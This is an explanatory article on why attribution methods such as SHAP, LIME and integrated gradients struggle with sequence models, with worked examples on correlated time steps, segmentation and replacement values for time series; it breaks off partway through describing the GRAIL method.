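# Why interpretability methods fall short on sequence models, and what quantitative alternatives exist

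## What do interpretability methods assume, and how do sequences differ from tables?

Interpretability research looks for ways to explain why a trained model produces its outputs. The need is greatest with deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of simple arithmetic with up to billions of learned weights. Anyone with the weights can check every step of the calculation, but a doctor can't learn from those steps why the model made a particular diagnosis. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or give meaning "in understandable terms to a human".

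The two main kinds of explanation are attribution and inspection. Attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to one output, and a heat map of these scores over the whole input is called a saliency map. In inspection, a researcher looks at the network's weights, or collects the inputs that most strongly activate one neuron, and judges what that component has learned to detect. In *Sequential Interpretability*, Shickel and Rashidi (2020) distinguish the two by what a user wants to know: how a network makes predictions in general (inspection) or why it made a particular prediction (saliency).

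*On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (2025) notes that most common attribution methods came from computer vision. Their logic is easiest to follow on a table. A sequence, an ordered list of values such as a heartbeat recording or a sentence, lacks several things that a table provides by default.

### Four attribution methods

Gradient saliency takes the least computation of these methods. Its attribution for each input is the gradient of the output with respect to that input, or the gradient's absolute value. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when the input changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network computes it for every input. However, it can miss an input's effect where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x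 goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the input's attribution is zero, although moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a replacement value x′ for every input, which stands for that input's absence (the literature usually says "baseline"). The method moves in a straight line from x′ to the real input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

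IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the flat example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is their product, 1, which equals the full change in output. In general, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, approximating the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient calls. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest using a black picture as x′ for images, and for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network).

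*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs no gradients. LIME makes many copies of an input with random parts switched off, runs the model on each copy, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. The parts are words in a text and patches of similar pixels in an image. Ribeiro and colleagues cap the number of words in an explanation because readers can't take in hundreds of weighted features.

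SHAP rests on an older idea. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players in a game. Treat the n inputs as players, and write v(S) for the model's output when only the inputs in the set S are present. The Shapley value of input i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S that leave out i.

The first bracket is the share of all n! possible orders in which exactly the members of the set S come before input i. The second is what i adds to S. The Shapley value is therefore the average effect of adding i, over every possible order of the inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought this into general use for machine learning. It defines v(S) as the expected output given only the inputs in S. Estimating that properly is hard, so a common shortcut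 fills in the missing inputs with values from other records, as if they were independent of the remaining inputs. An exact calculation is also difficult because it needs v for all 2ⁿ sets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, puts the practical limit at about 20 inputs. Above that limit, software estimates the Shapley value from a sample of orders or sets.

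### A table with two columns

The model f = 3a + 2b outputs 5 when both inputs are 1, and 0 when both are set to their replacement value of 0. Restoring a first raises the output from 0 to 3 and then to 5, while restoring b first raises it from 0 to 2 and then to 5. In both orders a adds 3 and b adds 2, so these are the Shapley values. Integrated gradients gives the same values because the gradients are constant and each input changes by 1. LIME does too, because a linear model with coefficients 3 and 2 exactly fits the outputs of the four on-off versions of the record (0, 2, 3 and 5). The plain gradients are also 3 and 2, but they match the contributions only because both inputs are 1. If a were 4, its contribution would be 12 and its gradient would still be 3.

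This agreement depends on the model being a sum. Sarpong and Commey work through f = ab, again with both inputs at 1. With replacement values of 0 for both inputs, integrated gradients and Shapley both split the output evenly. If the replacement value of a is 1 instead, integrated gradients assigns the whole output to b. Neither answer is wrong, because they compare the record with different replacement values. The two methods can also disagree when the replacement values are the same. For f = min(a, b), the smaller of the two inputs, with a = 1, b = 3 and replacement values of 0, integrated gradients credits a with the whole output, while Shapley splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective". Explanations also differ widely on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median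 rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Even so, a user of the two-column model knows what the numbers refer to. That rests on five features of the table.

- The columns are fixed. Column a holds the same quantity in every record.
- Each column has a name with a meaning outside the model, such as age or income.
- There are few of them, so exact or nearly exact calculation is possible and a person can read the result.
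- The columns depend on each other only weakly, so changing one while holding the others still gives a record that could exist.
- Some value can stand for "absent", such as the column's average or an explicit missing entry.

Real tables meet these conditions imperfectly. In credit scoring, for example, age, length of employment and account balance rise together. Sarpong and Commey warn that different definitions of an "absent" feature can then produce contradictory explanations, though they still call tabular models the "strongest fit" for SHAP. Tables and sequences differ in degree on the fourth condition and much more sharply on the first two.

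### A heartbeat and a sentence

A ten-second electrocardiogram sampled 500 times a second contains 5,000 voltages for each electrode lead. The 1,200th is the voltage 2.4 seconds into the recording, which might fall on the spike of a beat in one patient and on the pause between two beats in another. Starting the recording a tenth of a second later would move every value to a new position without changing the diagnosis, so the voltage at 2.4 seconds has no medical meaning by itself. Cardiologists look for features such as the width of a spike or the regularity of the gaps between beats, which no single sample contains.

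The other three conditions also fail. Five thousand inputs are far too many to compute exact Shapley values. Each voltage is almost equal to the one before it. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) calls a separate score for every feature at every step "structurally inadequate", partly for reasons like this. Zero volts can't represent an absent input, because a healthy heart produces close to zero volts between beats.

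A sentence fits these assumptions somewhat better. "The film was not good" has only five words, and each has a dictionary meaning. But the fourth word of one review has no connection to the fourth word of another, and reviews differ in length, so they have no fixed columns. The words also affect each other's meaning. "Good" is praise in most reviews, but "not" reverses it here. Sarpong and Commey identify this as the main problem with scores for single words, which leave out how words combine. Representing a missing word is also difficult, because deleting "not" produces a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, deleting "was" produces broken English, and a vector of zeros corresponds to no word.

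In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) tested nine explanation methods on a table, time series and images, using artificial data for which they could calculate the correct attributions. The table had three columns, which gives 8 possible sets of inputs. They made the time series by tracing the outlines of cartoon birds and recording the distance to the centre, for up to 1,251 steps. If each step is treated as a separate input, the number of possible sets for the longest series has 377 digits. To find how much a wing mattered, they erased it from the picture, recomputed the series and measured how much the model's output changed. Across all three kinds of data, the explanation methods showed "significant limitations".

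The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the data format, because the two models were of quite different kinds and differed widely in accuracy. The table's model had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.98, against 0.63 for the series model. Even so, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues could treat "the wing" as one feature only because they had the picture the series came from, and an electrocardiogram has no such picture.

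Images also differ from tables, because a pixel has no fixed meaning and resembles its neighbours. They are included here only for contrast with sequences, since a viewer can see what a highlighted patch of a photograph shows, but most people cannot tell what a stretch of raw signal shows.

### Three kinds of network for sequences

Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time. At step t, the network combines the new input xₜ with the hidden state, a vector from the previous step, to form a new hidden state: hₜ = g(xₜ, hₜ₋₁). The function g is the same at every step. Anything the network retains from the beginning of a sequence has to pass through every hidden state up to the end. The common variants, LSTM and GRU, add gates, which are learned factors between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state carries over at each step.

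Temporal convolutional networks slide short filters along the sequence instead of keeping a running memory. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as a steep rise, and later layers apply filters to the responses of earlier ones. Many of these networks use dilation, which means that the filters skip positions, with spacing that grows from layer to layer. With two-position filters and spacings of 1, 2, 4 and so on, ten layers let one output depend on 1,024 steps.

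Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, connect all positions directly. For each position, the network compares that position's vector with the vectors at the other positions and turns the comparisons into attention weights, which are positive numbers that sum to one. The position's new vector is a weighted sum over the sequence. This sum ignores order, so the network adds a code for each position to the input. Researchers often inspect the weights as an attention map, a grid with one row and one column per word.

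In all three designs, the vector at position t soon mixes information from many positions. For example, the vector at the word "good" in a transformer's tenth layer can contain a lot of information about the word "not".

### How research reached sequences

The first large surveys of the field barely covered these assumptions or how sequences differ from tables. Guidotti and colleagues called tables the data format that humans understand most easily. They reported that they knew of no work on the interpretability of models for data other than images, texts and tables.

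They had overlooked some studies that appear in the later review by Shickel and Rashidi. In one, from 2013, Lasko and colleagues plotted the first-layer weights of a network trained on patients' uric acid measurements and found detectors for upward and downward ramps. In another, from 2017, Wang and colleagues highlighted the segments of a time series most characteristic of a class. Shickel and Rashidi counted 29 studies on text, 24 on time series, 13 on discrete sequences and one on video. Attention was perhaps the most widespread technique. They found no study that used LIME on sequential data, four years after its publication. The best-known text example in the LIME paper barely counts as sequential, because its classifier used single words and ignored their order. Researchers have since developed many methods for time series, including TimeX, LEFTIST, MILLET and, more recently, *TimeSAE*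 (2026).

### Faithfulness, plausibility and the removal test

Interpretability methods often disagree, so users need a way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to a person. A saliency map that highlights the spikes of an electrocardiogram will seem sensible to a cardiologist whether or not the network used the spikes. An explanation can also look absurd but expose a real fault in the model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. The explanation pointed to words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost always in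 the atheism group.

Agreement with human annotations therefore measures plausibility. Sarpong and Commey point out that an attribution can match an expert's markings perfectly and still be unfaithful if the model relied on something the expert didn't mark.

The usual measure of faithfulness is the removal test, which removes the parts of the input that an attribution ranks highest and records how much the output changes. In the two-column example, removing a lowers the output from 5 to 2 and removing b lowers it only to 3, so a ranking that puts a first passes. Two common scores are comprehensiveness, the drop in output after removing the top-ranked parts, and sufficiency, the drop after keeping only those parts. A deletion curve plots the output as parts are removed in ranked order, and it should fall quickly if the ranking is faithful.

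The test needs a replacement value, just as the attribution did, and a network may react to a damaged input only because it is unlike the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection in 2017. They could find no empirical test that showed whether a bad score came from the altered data, errors in the model or errors in the attribution method, so they turned to mathematical requirements such as completeness. They considered the problem less serious for linear models, where removing one input cannot cause unexpected interactions among the rest.

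## Why do attributions mislead when neighbouring time steps are correlated?

When neighbouring values in a series move together, an early value can predict a model's output even if the model never uses it. Suppose a model reads a patient's heart rate at 10:01 and ignores the rate at 10:00. The two rates are usually close, so the earlier one still helps predict the output. This is a mediated effect, because the earlier rate influences the output only through the later one. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, a paper from July 2026, uses examples small enough to check by hand to argue that common attribution methods confuse mediated effects with direct ones.

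### Two models with the same score

The paper's series has only two steps, and the second follows the first:

X₂ = δX₁ + ε

The number δ sets how strongly X₂ depends on X₁, and ε is random noise with an average of zero. Two models forecast the next value:

f₁ = βX₂

f₂ = βX₂ + γX₁

None of the weights is zero, so f₂ uses X₁ and f₁ does not. An attribution method should therefore give X₁ a score of zero under f₁ and a nonzero score under f₂.

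One way to score X₁ is to measure how much the expected output changes when we learn the value of X₁. If X₁ = x, the expected value of X₂ is δx. Under f₁, the expected output therefore differs from its overall average by βδ(x − x̄), where x̄ is the average of X₁. Averaging the absolute value of this shift over the data gives |βδ| × MAD, where MAD is the mean absolute deviation of X₁ from x̄. f₂ adds a direct effect γ to the mediated effect βδ, so the score becomes |βδ + γ| × MAD.

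When β = 1, δ = 0.5 and γ = −1, X₁ scores 0.5 × MAD under both models, so no threshold on the score can separate the model that uses X₁ from the one that doesn't. In f₂, a direct effect of −1 and a mediated effect of +0.5 add up to −0.5, which is the same size as the purely mediated effect in f₁. When γ = −0.5, the two effects in f₂ cancel, and X₁ scores zero even though the model uses it.

The scores for f₁ and f₂ tie only because they ignore sign. A signed score would be positive for one model and negative for the other. But signed scores can also tie, as with the models X₂ and 0.5X₂ + 0.25X₁, which both give X₁ an effect of +0.5 although only the second uses X₁.

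### Two models that agree on all real data

The paper's other example removes the noise, so that X₂ = δX₁ exactly. Every series that can occur now lies on a straight line in the plane of X₁ and X₂. A third model adds a term that is zero on that line:

f₃ = βX₂ + γ(X₂ − δX₁)

f₃ and f₁ give identical forecasts for real data. But the gradient of f₃ with respect to X₁ is −γδ, even at points on the line, because it measures how the forecast changes when X₁ changes and X₂ is held fixed, which moves the input off the line. Inputs that could really occur are called on-manifold, and all others off-manifold.

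Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, showed that this construction is general, even though it looks contrived. When some expression in the inputs is always zero on real data, adding a multiple of it to a model changes the model's formula but not its output on that data. The resulting models fit equally well, so the training data don't determine which one is learned. In an electrocardiogram, for example, consecutive voltages are nearly equal, so some multiple of their difference could be added to a network with little effect on its output.

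### A stricter definition of faithfulness

From these examples the July 2026 paper derives two conditions for an attribution method.

- On-manifold evaluation: two models that agree on all data that can occur must receive the same attributions.
- Conditional separation: an input must score zero if it carries no further information about the output once the other inputs are known.

The conditions support a graph-based definition of faithfulness. The model's graph has a node for every input value and every forecast value. An arrow runs from an input to a forecast if the input still carries information about that forecast when all other inputs and forecasts stay fixed. An attribution method also produces a graph, with an arrow wherever a score exceeds some threshold. The explanation is "DAG-faithful" (after "directed acyclic graph") if both graphs imply the same conditional independences, which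 is a stricter requirement than the removal test.

The definition fails in the paper's own noise-free example. If X₂ = δX₁ exactly, each input adds nothing once the other is known, so neither gets an arrow. The forecast would then depend on no input, even though f₁ = βX₂. The paper still draws the arrow from X₂.

Near-copies cause a milder version of the problem for any score computed by removing one input at a time. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) used a forecasting task built around two noisy copies of the same signal, correlated at 0.98. Removing one copy at a time credited the pair with about 50% of their combined value, because the remaining copy supplied nearly the same information as the missing one. Shapley values credited the pair with about 104%.

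On-manifold evaluation is also sensitive to noise. Adding even a little normally distributed noise to the series makes every value of X₂ possible for a given X₁. Then f₁ and f₃ no longer agree on all possible data, and X₁ regains its arrow under f₃. Real signals always contain some noise, so a practical version of the condition needs a cut-off for how improbable an input may be.

### How eight methods scored

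The paper applied eight methods to the three models. KernelSHAP is the standard sampling version of SHAP, TimeSHAP and ShapTime adapt SHAP to sequences, and TS-MULE adapts LIME. The other four use gradients. Among them, temporal integrated gradients extends integrated gradients to time series, and SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The table gives the score of X₁.

| Method | f₁ (should be 0) | f₂ (should be above 0) | f₃ (should be 0) |
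|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

All eight methods fail under f₃. The gradient methods succeed on f₁ and f₂ because a gradient with respect to X₁ holds X₂ fixed, which excludes the effect X₁ has through X₂. Their scores are consistent with weights of γ = δ = 0.5, which give X₁ a gradient of 0.5 in f₂ and −0.25 in f₃.

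Two of the paper's verdicts on the other methods are weak. ShapTime passes under f₂ only because it gives X₁ a large score under every model. TS-MULE fails under f₁ because of a score of 0.01, but the paper counts the same score as a detection when Dynamask, a method designed for time, gives it to X₁ under f₂. FIT and WinIT, two other methods designed for time, gave X₁ a score of zero under all three models.

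### Why KernelSHAP passed under f₁

The paper also offers a proof that SHAP is not DAG-faithful, using a model of the same form as f₁. According to the proof sketch, both variants of SHAP give X₁ credit, but this contradicts the table, where KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP are at 0.00. The discrepancy comes from how the two variants handle a missing input.

Conditional (or observational) SHAP follows Lundberg and Lee's definition and replaces missing inputs with values that are likely given the known ones. Interventional SHAP, a common shortcut, ignores any connection between missing and known inputs. The two agree only when the inputs are independent, as Sarpong and Commey point out, but neighbouring time steps are correlated.

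Suppose f₁ has β = 1 and δ = 0.5, both inputs average zero, and we want to explain the forecast for X₁ = 2 and X₂ = 1. The output is 1 and the average output is 0.

- Conditional SHAP: adding X₁ first raises the expected output from 0 to 1, because X₁ = 2 predicts X₂ = 1. Adding it after X₂ changes nothing. The average is 0.5, so X₁ gets half the credit.
- Interventional SHAP: with X₁ known and X₂ missing, X₂ keeps its average of 0. Adding X₁ changes nothing in either order, and X₂ gets all the credit.

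Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum gave an earlier example of this kind in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019). Their model outputs its first input and ignores the second, which is always a copy of the first. Conditional SHAP gives the ignored input a score of plus or minus ¼, and interventional SHAP gives it zero. They also pointed out that KernelSHAP in practice computes the interventional version.

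For linear models, an input's interventional SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*). This formula accounts for KernelSHAP's whole row in the table. The weight of X₁ is 0 in f₁, γ in f₂ and −γδ in f₃. If γ = δ = 0.5 and X₁ follows a standard normal distribution, the average absolute scores should be 0, 0.40 and 0.20. The reported values are 0.00, 0.42 and 0.20.

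The proof sketch therefore works for conditional SHAP but not for interventional SHAP. The paper's broader conclusion still holds for both, because conditional SHAP violates conditional separation under f₁ and interventional SHAP violates on-manifold evaluation under f₃. Some of the confusion arises because the SHAP literature often calls the interventional version "marginal", while the "marginal influence" in the paper's derivation is a conditional expectation.

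### Is off-manifold behaviour worth explaining?

Whether a score of 0.25 under f₃ is a mistake depends on what the user wants to know. Suppose a sensor fault corrupts X₁ and leaves X₂ intact. With γ = δ = 0.5, each unit of error in X₁ shifts f₃'s forecast by 0.25 and has no effect on f₁'s. An engineer predicting how the system will respond to such faults needs this number, and an on-manifold method would hide it.

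Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional version on similar grounds. They argue that a program's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the quantities they represent affect each other in the world, so removing an input should break its correlation with the others. In their experiments on linear models, interventional SHAP came closer than conditional SHAP to the true attributions. However, they defined an input's true attribution as its weight times its distance from the average, which is the interventional formula, so the experiments could hardly have favoured conditional SHAP.

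Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on the application. For a bank's rejected loan applicants, they want attributions that are true to the model. They trained a model to predict defaults, then replaced up to ten of each applicant's highest-ranked features with their averages. The predicted risk fell much further when they ranked the features with interventional SHAP. This result is nearly guaranteed, because for a linear model, interventional scores are the changes that such a replacement produces.

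Their second case is biological research, where the model is only a means of learning about the data. They used gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Their sparse linear model tended to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes because it spread credit to correlated genes that the model had left out. A different linear model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, did about as well with interventional SHAP. Fitting that model took seconds, while calculating conditional SHAP took six hours.

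Frye and colleagues make the strongest case against off-manifold scores. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then adjusted a copy to suppress its dependence on sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. Interventional SHAP gave sex a score of zero in the adjusted network, which would have reassured an auditor. Conditional SHAP, however, explained both networks similarly. The adjusted network was in effect an f₃, because its formula avoided sex but its outputs still reflected it.

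Another experiment resembles a search for anomalies in a signal. Each record held 20 noisy readings of one hidden value, and in 1% of records the first five readings followed the opposite value. A detector found these outliers with 100% accuracy, so a correct explanation should rank those five readings highest. Interventional SHAP failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and for two-thirds at the highest. It failed because it mixed values from different records, which broke the correlations between readings and created new outliers during the calculation. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors.

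Mediated effects can also be worth reporting. If X₁ causes X₂, intervening on the patient at the first step will change the forecast of f₁, even though f₁ uses only X₂. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) splits an input's total effect into direct and indirect parts, given a causal graph. In the worked example, X₁ would keep its half of the credit, all of it labelled indirect. Asymmetric Shapley values, an earlier proposal, count only orders in which causes come before effects, so X₁ would get all the credit and X₂ none. The package *shapr* (2025) offers both versions alongside conditional SHAP and can explain forecasts over several horizons.

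*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) proposes a compromise. The method fixes the known inputs and draws the others independently, as interventional SHAP does, but counts only the draws that a classifier labels realistic. This protects the scores from off-manifold changes to the model. It doesn't help much with f₁ when the noise is small. If X₁ = 2, the only realistic values of X₂ are close to 1, so X₁ again receives about half the credit.

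In practice, people often use whichever version their software defaults to. Recent releases of widely used implementations such as TreeSHAP default to the interventional version, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). Users may prefer this default. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated as clearest a variant that draws every missing input independently of the others, which makes the off-manifold problem worse.

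### A score for every source, target and lag

The July 2026 paper proposes replacing the usual list of scores with a tensor, a table with more than two dimensions. Each entry measures how much one variable at one past step influences the forecast of one target variable. With D variables and T past steps, the tensor has D × D × T entries for each forecast step. Averaging these tensors over many inputs gives a global version, and each entry whose magnitude exceeds a threshold becomes an arrow in the graph.

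The tensor format does not solve the problem by itself. In the two-step examples, there is one variable and one forecast, so the tensor has two entries, the same as an ordinary list of attributions. The method that computes the entries must still satisfy the two conditions, and finding such a method is what the paper calls the central open problem. The paper suggests integrated gradients along the time axis as one way to evaluate on-manifold, although temporal integrated gradients failed under f₃ in its own test. Averaging can also erase a real arrow unless the method removes the signs first. Under f₂, interventional SHAP gives X₁ positive scores for some inputs and negative scores for others, and these average to exactly zero.

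The proposed check on real data conflicts with the first condition. Under this check, if an explanation shows no arrow from an input, changing that input while the rest of the window stays fixed should not change the forecast. For f₃, the correct graph has no arrow from X₁, but changing X₁ alone does change the forecast.

Some recent methods already produce a table of the right shape. Zhao and colleagues compute a Shapley value for every feature at every past step, separately for each forecast step and target. They replace missing values with the feature's training average, which gives the model off-manifold inputs. In an artificial test, they planted signals centred at steps 9.5 and 17.5 of a 24-step window, and the method located them at 9.7 and 17.0. But they drew each step of the artificial series independently of its neighbours, so the test left out the difficulty that f₁ illustrates.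 In 26 of 27 runs on real forecasting data, removing inputs in order of their Shapley values degraded the forecasts faster than removing them in the order of a one-at-a-time ranking. That advantage did not persist when the test filled the gaps with values conditioned on the remaining data.

A theoretical argument also favours gradients. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, prove that under certain assumptions a past value directly causes a target exactly when a gradient-based measure of its influence is above zero. The assumptions include independent noise, no causes within the same time step, and no exact cancellation of the kind that occurs in f₂ when γ = −βδ. In simulations, gradient-based scores from a trained transformer identified the source, target and lag of causal links at least as well as established methods for finding causes. Gradients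 likewise succeeded on f₁ and f₂. The theorem does not cover f₃, which has no noise. It also assumes that the model has learned the data's true distribution, and an imperfect network may use inputs that do not cause the target.

For a single series, a simpler method comes closest to meeting both conditions. Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado (2026), in *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series*, replace one past value with a prediction from all the others and measure how much the forecast changes. The idea comes from *Understanding complex predictive models with Ghost Variables* (2019). Applied to the three models, it gives the right answer each time:

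- Under f₁ the replacement has no effect, because the model ignores X₁.
- Under f₂ the forecast changes, because X₂ predicts X₁ only imperfectly.
- Under f₃ the data have no noise, so X₂ predicts X₁ exactly and the replacement equals the original.

Cardenas and colleagues tested their scores on a simulated series in which each value depended directly on the first and third values before it, but not on the second. They replaced each removed value with the model's one-step forecast, which gave more stable results than a regression on the other values. The first and third steps back had the two highest scores for both a classical statistical model and an LSTM.

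The method has the same limitation as the graph definition. In the noise-free series, X₁ predicts X₂ exactly, so X₂ also scores zero. A predicted value can be off-manifold too. If X₁ is always either −1 or 1 and the other values don't reveal which, the best prediction is 0, which never occurs. Extending the approach to many variables would require predicting each value from all the others, of which there are 59,999 in a ten-second electrocardiogram with 12 leads. Any prediction error would become an attribution error.

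## What is one feature of a sequence, and how can it be removed?

Most attribution methods for time series give every time step its own score, which can mean tens of thousands of scores for a long signal. Other methods group neighbouring time steps and give each group one score. A group can be a fixed window of, say, 50 samples, or a segment between points where an algorithm detects a change in the signal. It can also be a region that an expert would recognise, such as one of the three main parts of a heartbeat: the P wave, when the upper chambers of the heart activate; the QRS complex, the sharp spike when the lower chambers activate; and the T wave, when the lower chambers recover.

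A method must also choose a replacement value for each group it removes. Both choices affect the scores, even for a very simple model.

### How the unit changes the score

Suppose a model measures how far the middle of three samples rises above its neighbours:

f = x₂ − (x₁ + x₃)/2

The model outputs 1 for the samples 1, 2, 1. Because the model is linear, a sample's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the sample and its replacement value, and a group's score is the sum of its samples' Shapley values.

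| Unit | Scores with replacement value 0 | Scores with replacement value 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single samples | −0.5, 2, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| First two samples, then the third | 1.5, −0.5 | 1, 0 |
| All three together | 1 | 1 |

All the scores are correct Shapley values, and each set adds up to 1. The middle sample's score of 2 reflects its height above zero when the replacement value is 0, but when the replacement value is 1, its score reflects its height above the neighbouring samples, which is what the model measures. In the second row, a window boundary splits the spike, and the 1.5 in the first column matches neither the peak nor the whole spike.

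Heat maps and removal tests need a score for every step, so software often has to convert group scores into step scores. If a group of three steps has a score of 1, copying that score to each step gives a total of 3. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) divide the score by the group's length instead, which improved results on removal tests in the vast majority of their experiments. This keeps the total at 1, but each step gets a third, so a peak within the group looks no more important than the other two steps.

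### WindowSHAP, TS-MULE and LIMESegment

Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, in *WindowSHAP*, calculate Shapley values for windows, and offer three ways to form them:

- The stationary version cuts the series into windows of equal length.
- The sliding version compares one window with everything outside it, moves the window along, and averages the scores where positions overlap. This helps with steps that would otherwise fall at a boundary.
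- The dynamic version starts with the whole series as one window. It halves any window whose score exceeds a threshold, and stops when none does or when it reaches a maximum number of windows.

One dataset in *WindowSHAP* had 62 variables over 120 hours for each patient with a brain injury, and KernelSHAP needed about 90 GB of memory to explain a prediction. Merging every ten steps into one window cut the computing time by 80%. Windows don't always save enough memory, though. *DynSurvX* (2026) had to limit WindowSHAP to a subset of the possible window combinations because there wasn't enough memory for all of them.

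Nayebi and colleagues also see an advantage in cancellation. Neighbouring steps often get scores of nearly equal size and opposite sign, and merging them shows that together they have little effect. But cancellation can also make the dynamic version miss effects. If the first half of a record raises the predicted risk by 0.2 and the second half lowers it by 0.2, the whole record scores zero and the algorithm never splits it.

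In removal tests on three hospital datasets, WindowSHAP had a clear advantage on one, which contained vital signs and readings from inside the skull. On the other two, TimeSHAP roughly matched it once, and KernelSHAP slightly beat it on one test.

In *TS-MULE*, Schlegel, Vo and colleagues (2021) adapted LIME to forecasting. They were concerned that equal windows cut through meaningful patterns, so they added five other ways to segment a series. One makes the windows longer towards the end. Three use the matrix profile, which records how far each stretch of the series is from its closest match elsewhere. A sudden change in the profile can mark the edge of a repeated pattern. The last converts values into letters according to their height and treats each run of the same letter as a segment.

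Schlegel and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked steps with zeros and compared the damage to the forecast with the damage from random replacement. Equal windows worked well for inputs of 24 steps, and one of the matrix profile methods did better for inputs of 72. For one of the three networks on traffic data, however, five of the six segmentations did worse than random. They suggest that this happened because the network's forecasts were poor.

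LIMESegment changes more of LIME. Sivill and Flach (2022), in *LIMESegment*, asked what the parts of a time series should be, how to alter them realistically, and which altered copies count as close to the original. Lecture notes from the University of Würzburg set out the procedure:

1. Correlate every short window with every other, and link each one to its closest match. Adjacent windows that match each other best form a segment.
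2. To remove a segment, find a frequency that persists through the recording and fill the gap with that background alone.
3. Weight the altered copies by dynamic time warping, a distance that lets one series stretch or shrink to line up with another.
4. Fit LIME's linear model to the results.

Elaborate segmentation has brought little measurable benefit. Papadeas and colleagues compared eight segmentations, including LIMESegment's, on five datasets and four classifiers. The number of segments mattered more than how the algorithm chose them, and equal-length windows beat most specialised methods. For most pairs of dataset and classifier, the results barely varied, which could also mean that the removal tests weren't sensitive enough to distinguish good segments from bad.

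A segmentation algorithm based only on the signal may also miss what the model uses. *ShapeX* (2025) makes this objection to change-point methods. It instead segments the signal using shapelets, short shapes characteristic of one class, and calculates Shapley values for the segments.

### Why a flat line is a signal

Once the units are fixed, something has to fill the gaps. The usual choices are:

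- zero, the default in some software
- an average, either over the series or over all training examples at the same time step
- random noise
- a blurred signal made from values at adjacent times, as in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (2021), the paper behind Dynamask
- a signal from a generative model trained to produce realistic data, as in *Explaining time series classifiers through meaningful perturbation and optimisation*.

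Replacing part of an ECG with zeros or the series average produces a flat line. In place of a QRS complex, a flat line looks like a missed beat or a loose electrode. This may change the network's output sharply, and the attribution will then include the effect of the missing spike as well as the contribution of the real one. A tenth of a second later, between the QRS complex and the T wave, a nearly flat line is normal in a healthy heart, and a raised one can indicate a blocked artery. Flattening a raised line there makes the heart look healthy.

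The other simple fillers have similar problems. Noise adds rapid fluctuations that the original may not have had. Blurring a QRS complex makes it lower and wider, and a wide QRS complex is itself a sign of disease.

The best filler can also depend on the test. Papadeas and colleagues compared zeros with training averages for a network that classified stars by their changing brightness. They concluded that the better choice depended on what the removal test put in the gaps, but they contradict themselves about which was better under which test.

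### How GRAIL redraws a region

Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, build the replacement from the data. Their method has five steps.

1. **Segment the signal.** For a heartbeat, GRAIL uses the P wave, QRS complex and T wave that cardiologists have marked, and treats the rest as background. Without such marks, an algorithm finds the regions.
2. **Describe each region by named features.** The default features are the region's average level, its slope, its variability, and the height and position of its largest peak. A clinical version uses quantities such as the width of the QRS complex.
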